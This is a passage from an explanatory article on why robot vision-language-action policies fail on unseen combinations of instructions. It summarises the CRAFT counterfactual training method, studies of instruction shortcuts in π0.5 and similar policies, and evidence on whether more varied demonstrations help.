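Some instructions ask for a new combination of familiar steps. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies on such instructions in simulation, using four cubes and four plates in the same four colours. The demonstrations cover only the four same-colour combinations, such as the blue cube on the blue plate, with 50 for each, and the other 12 combinations are for testing. A second test adds a button to press and uses two colours, and its demonstrations cover two of the eight combinations.

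Every scene contains all the cubes and plates, and the demonstrations of each combination start from the same 50 layouts. The first picture doesn't show which task to do, so a policy has to read the instruction to pick up the right cube. But once the blue cube is in the gripper, the policy can predict the blue plate from the picture alone.

Their method, CRAFT, trains on counterfactual pairs, each of which combines a picture from a demonstration with a changed instruction. For example, the picture may show the gripper holding the blue cube, while the instruction now asks for the green plate. No demonstration contains the right movements for this pair. Copying them from another demonstration wouldn't work either, because the arm would start from a different position. CRAFT gets around this by splitting the input to the action expert into two parts:

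1. The state vectors come from the image alone. The skill vectors come from the image and the instruction, and should represent the current step, such as "place on the green plate".
2. A vision-language model marks where each step begins in the demonstrations. An added loss then makes the skill vectors interchangeable between demonstrations of the same step, but not between different steps.
3. For the counterfactual pair, CRAFT computes the skill vectors and combines them with the state vectors from a real demonstration of placing a cube on the green plate. Training adjusts the skill vectors until the action expert outputs the movements from that demonstration.
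4. If the changed instruction affects only a later step, the correct movements stay the same, and CRAFT trains on the original ones.

The table gives success rates on the 12 new combinations. "Skill composition" trains on the separate steps and runs them one after another.

| Method | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 8.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 46.3% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
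| Fine-tuning only the action expert | 21.1% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| CAG | 66.5% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| Skill composition | 25.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| CRAFT | 84.2% | 64.3% | 72.1% |

CRAFT's success rate on the demonstrated combinations stayed at 94% or higher. With the extra button, it scored 62.6%, 40.7% and 31.9% on new combinations, while no other method exceeded 21.8%. On a real robot arm with π0.5, it succeeded in 43 of 60 trials with new combinations, compared with 9 for ordinary fine-tuning.

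Both kinds of changed instruction were necessary. π0.5 scored 14.7% when CRAFT changed only the current step, and 0.4% when it changed only later ones. The simulated scores are probably somewhat too high, because Yang and colleagues chose the best version of each policy using the same trials they report. They did this for every method, though, and the gaps between methods are large.

Whether a vision shortcut caused the failures is less certain. Each demonstrated instruction names one colour twice, so a policy could also have learned to read only one of the colour words. Each cube starts in the same quarter of the table as its matching plate, so no demonstration shows the arm carrying a cube to another quarter.

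### When the words select a remembered place

A policy can respond to the instruction without looking for the object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six policies by asking for a different object in a familiar scene. Three, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to where the original task's object stood. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to where the requested object had stood in training. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut. A policy could learn this shortcut even if every cell in the two-table example contained demonstrations, as long as the cup always stood in the same spot.

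When researchers moved the requested object but left the instruction unchanged, π0.5 usually went to the old position, even though the attention from the object's name to the camera image had shifted to the new one. They then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movements, one through the image and one directly from the words to the action expert. By a strict count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials, compared with none when the image route was blocked and 64 when the direct route was blocked. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. π0.5 therefore does use what it sees, but the direct route often overrides it. Tests in familiar scenes can't detect this because both routes lead to the same place.

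### Would more varied demonstrations be enough?

If the shortcut arises because the training data lacks some combinations of scene and instruction, developers could add those combinations and train as usual. Lian and colleagues themselves call collecting ambiguous scenes, where several tasks are possible, the fundamental long-term solution.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) tested this on a real robot arm, using 400 demonstrations for each policy. One policy trained on a single layout of the objects, and another on four layouts in which the same instruction required different movements. With the objects in new positions, the first succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30. Training on matched pairs of layouts together raised this to 35, but that increase could be due to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from varying the layouts, which required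 no additional demonstrations. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind helped much less. In LIBERO, increasing the training data from 25% to 100% of the original demonstrations still left success with swapped objects or new requests at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks.

However, only some kinds of variety help. Chen and colleagues first tried mirroring the scenes of one LIBERO suite from front to back. This changed the correct movements but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the policy couldn't easily tell which movement was right. Its success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, solved the problem. Varying one part of the instruction also doesn't teach the policy to follow the other parts. In another suite, the new demonstrations varied where the bowl had to go, and in most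 trials the policy no longer took it to the original destination. But every instruction in that suite mentioned the bowl, and when Chen and colleagues asked for a different object, the policy still picked up the bowl.

Covering every combination of object and destination soon requires a large number of demonstrations. At 50 demonstrations per combination, four cubes and four plates need 800, compared with 200 for the same-colour combinations alone. With 20 objects and 20 destinations, the numbers rise to 20,000 and 1,000. CRAFT needs only the smaller number, but it requires a fixed order of steps and at least one demonstration of every step.

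Demonstrating some combinations of object and destination may not be enough for a policy to handle the rest. The pick-and-place tasks in LIBERO Goal cover six of 15 combinations. Yang and colleagues tested four released policies on five of the missing ones. π0.5 succeeded 50.9% of the time and the others between 2.0% and 19.5%, while all four averaged at least 88% on the demonstrated combinations. For the coloured cubes, Yang and colleagues didn't test how much a few mixed-colour demonstrations would improve ordinary fine-tuning, so the number needed to match CRAFT is unknown.
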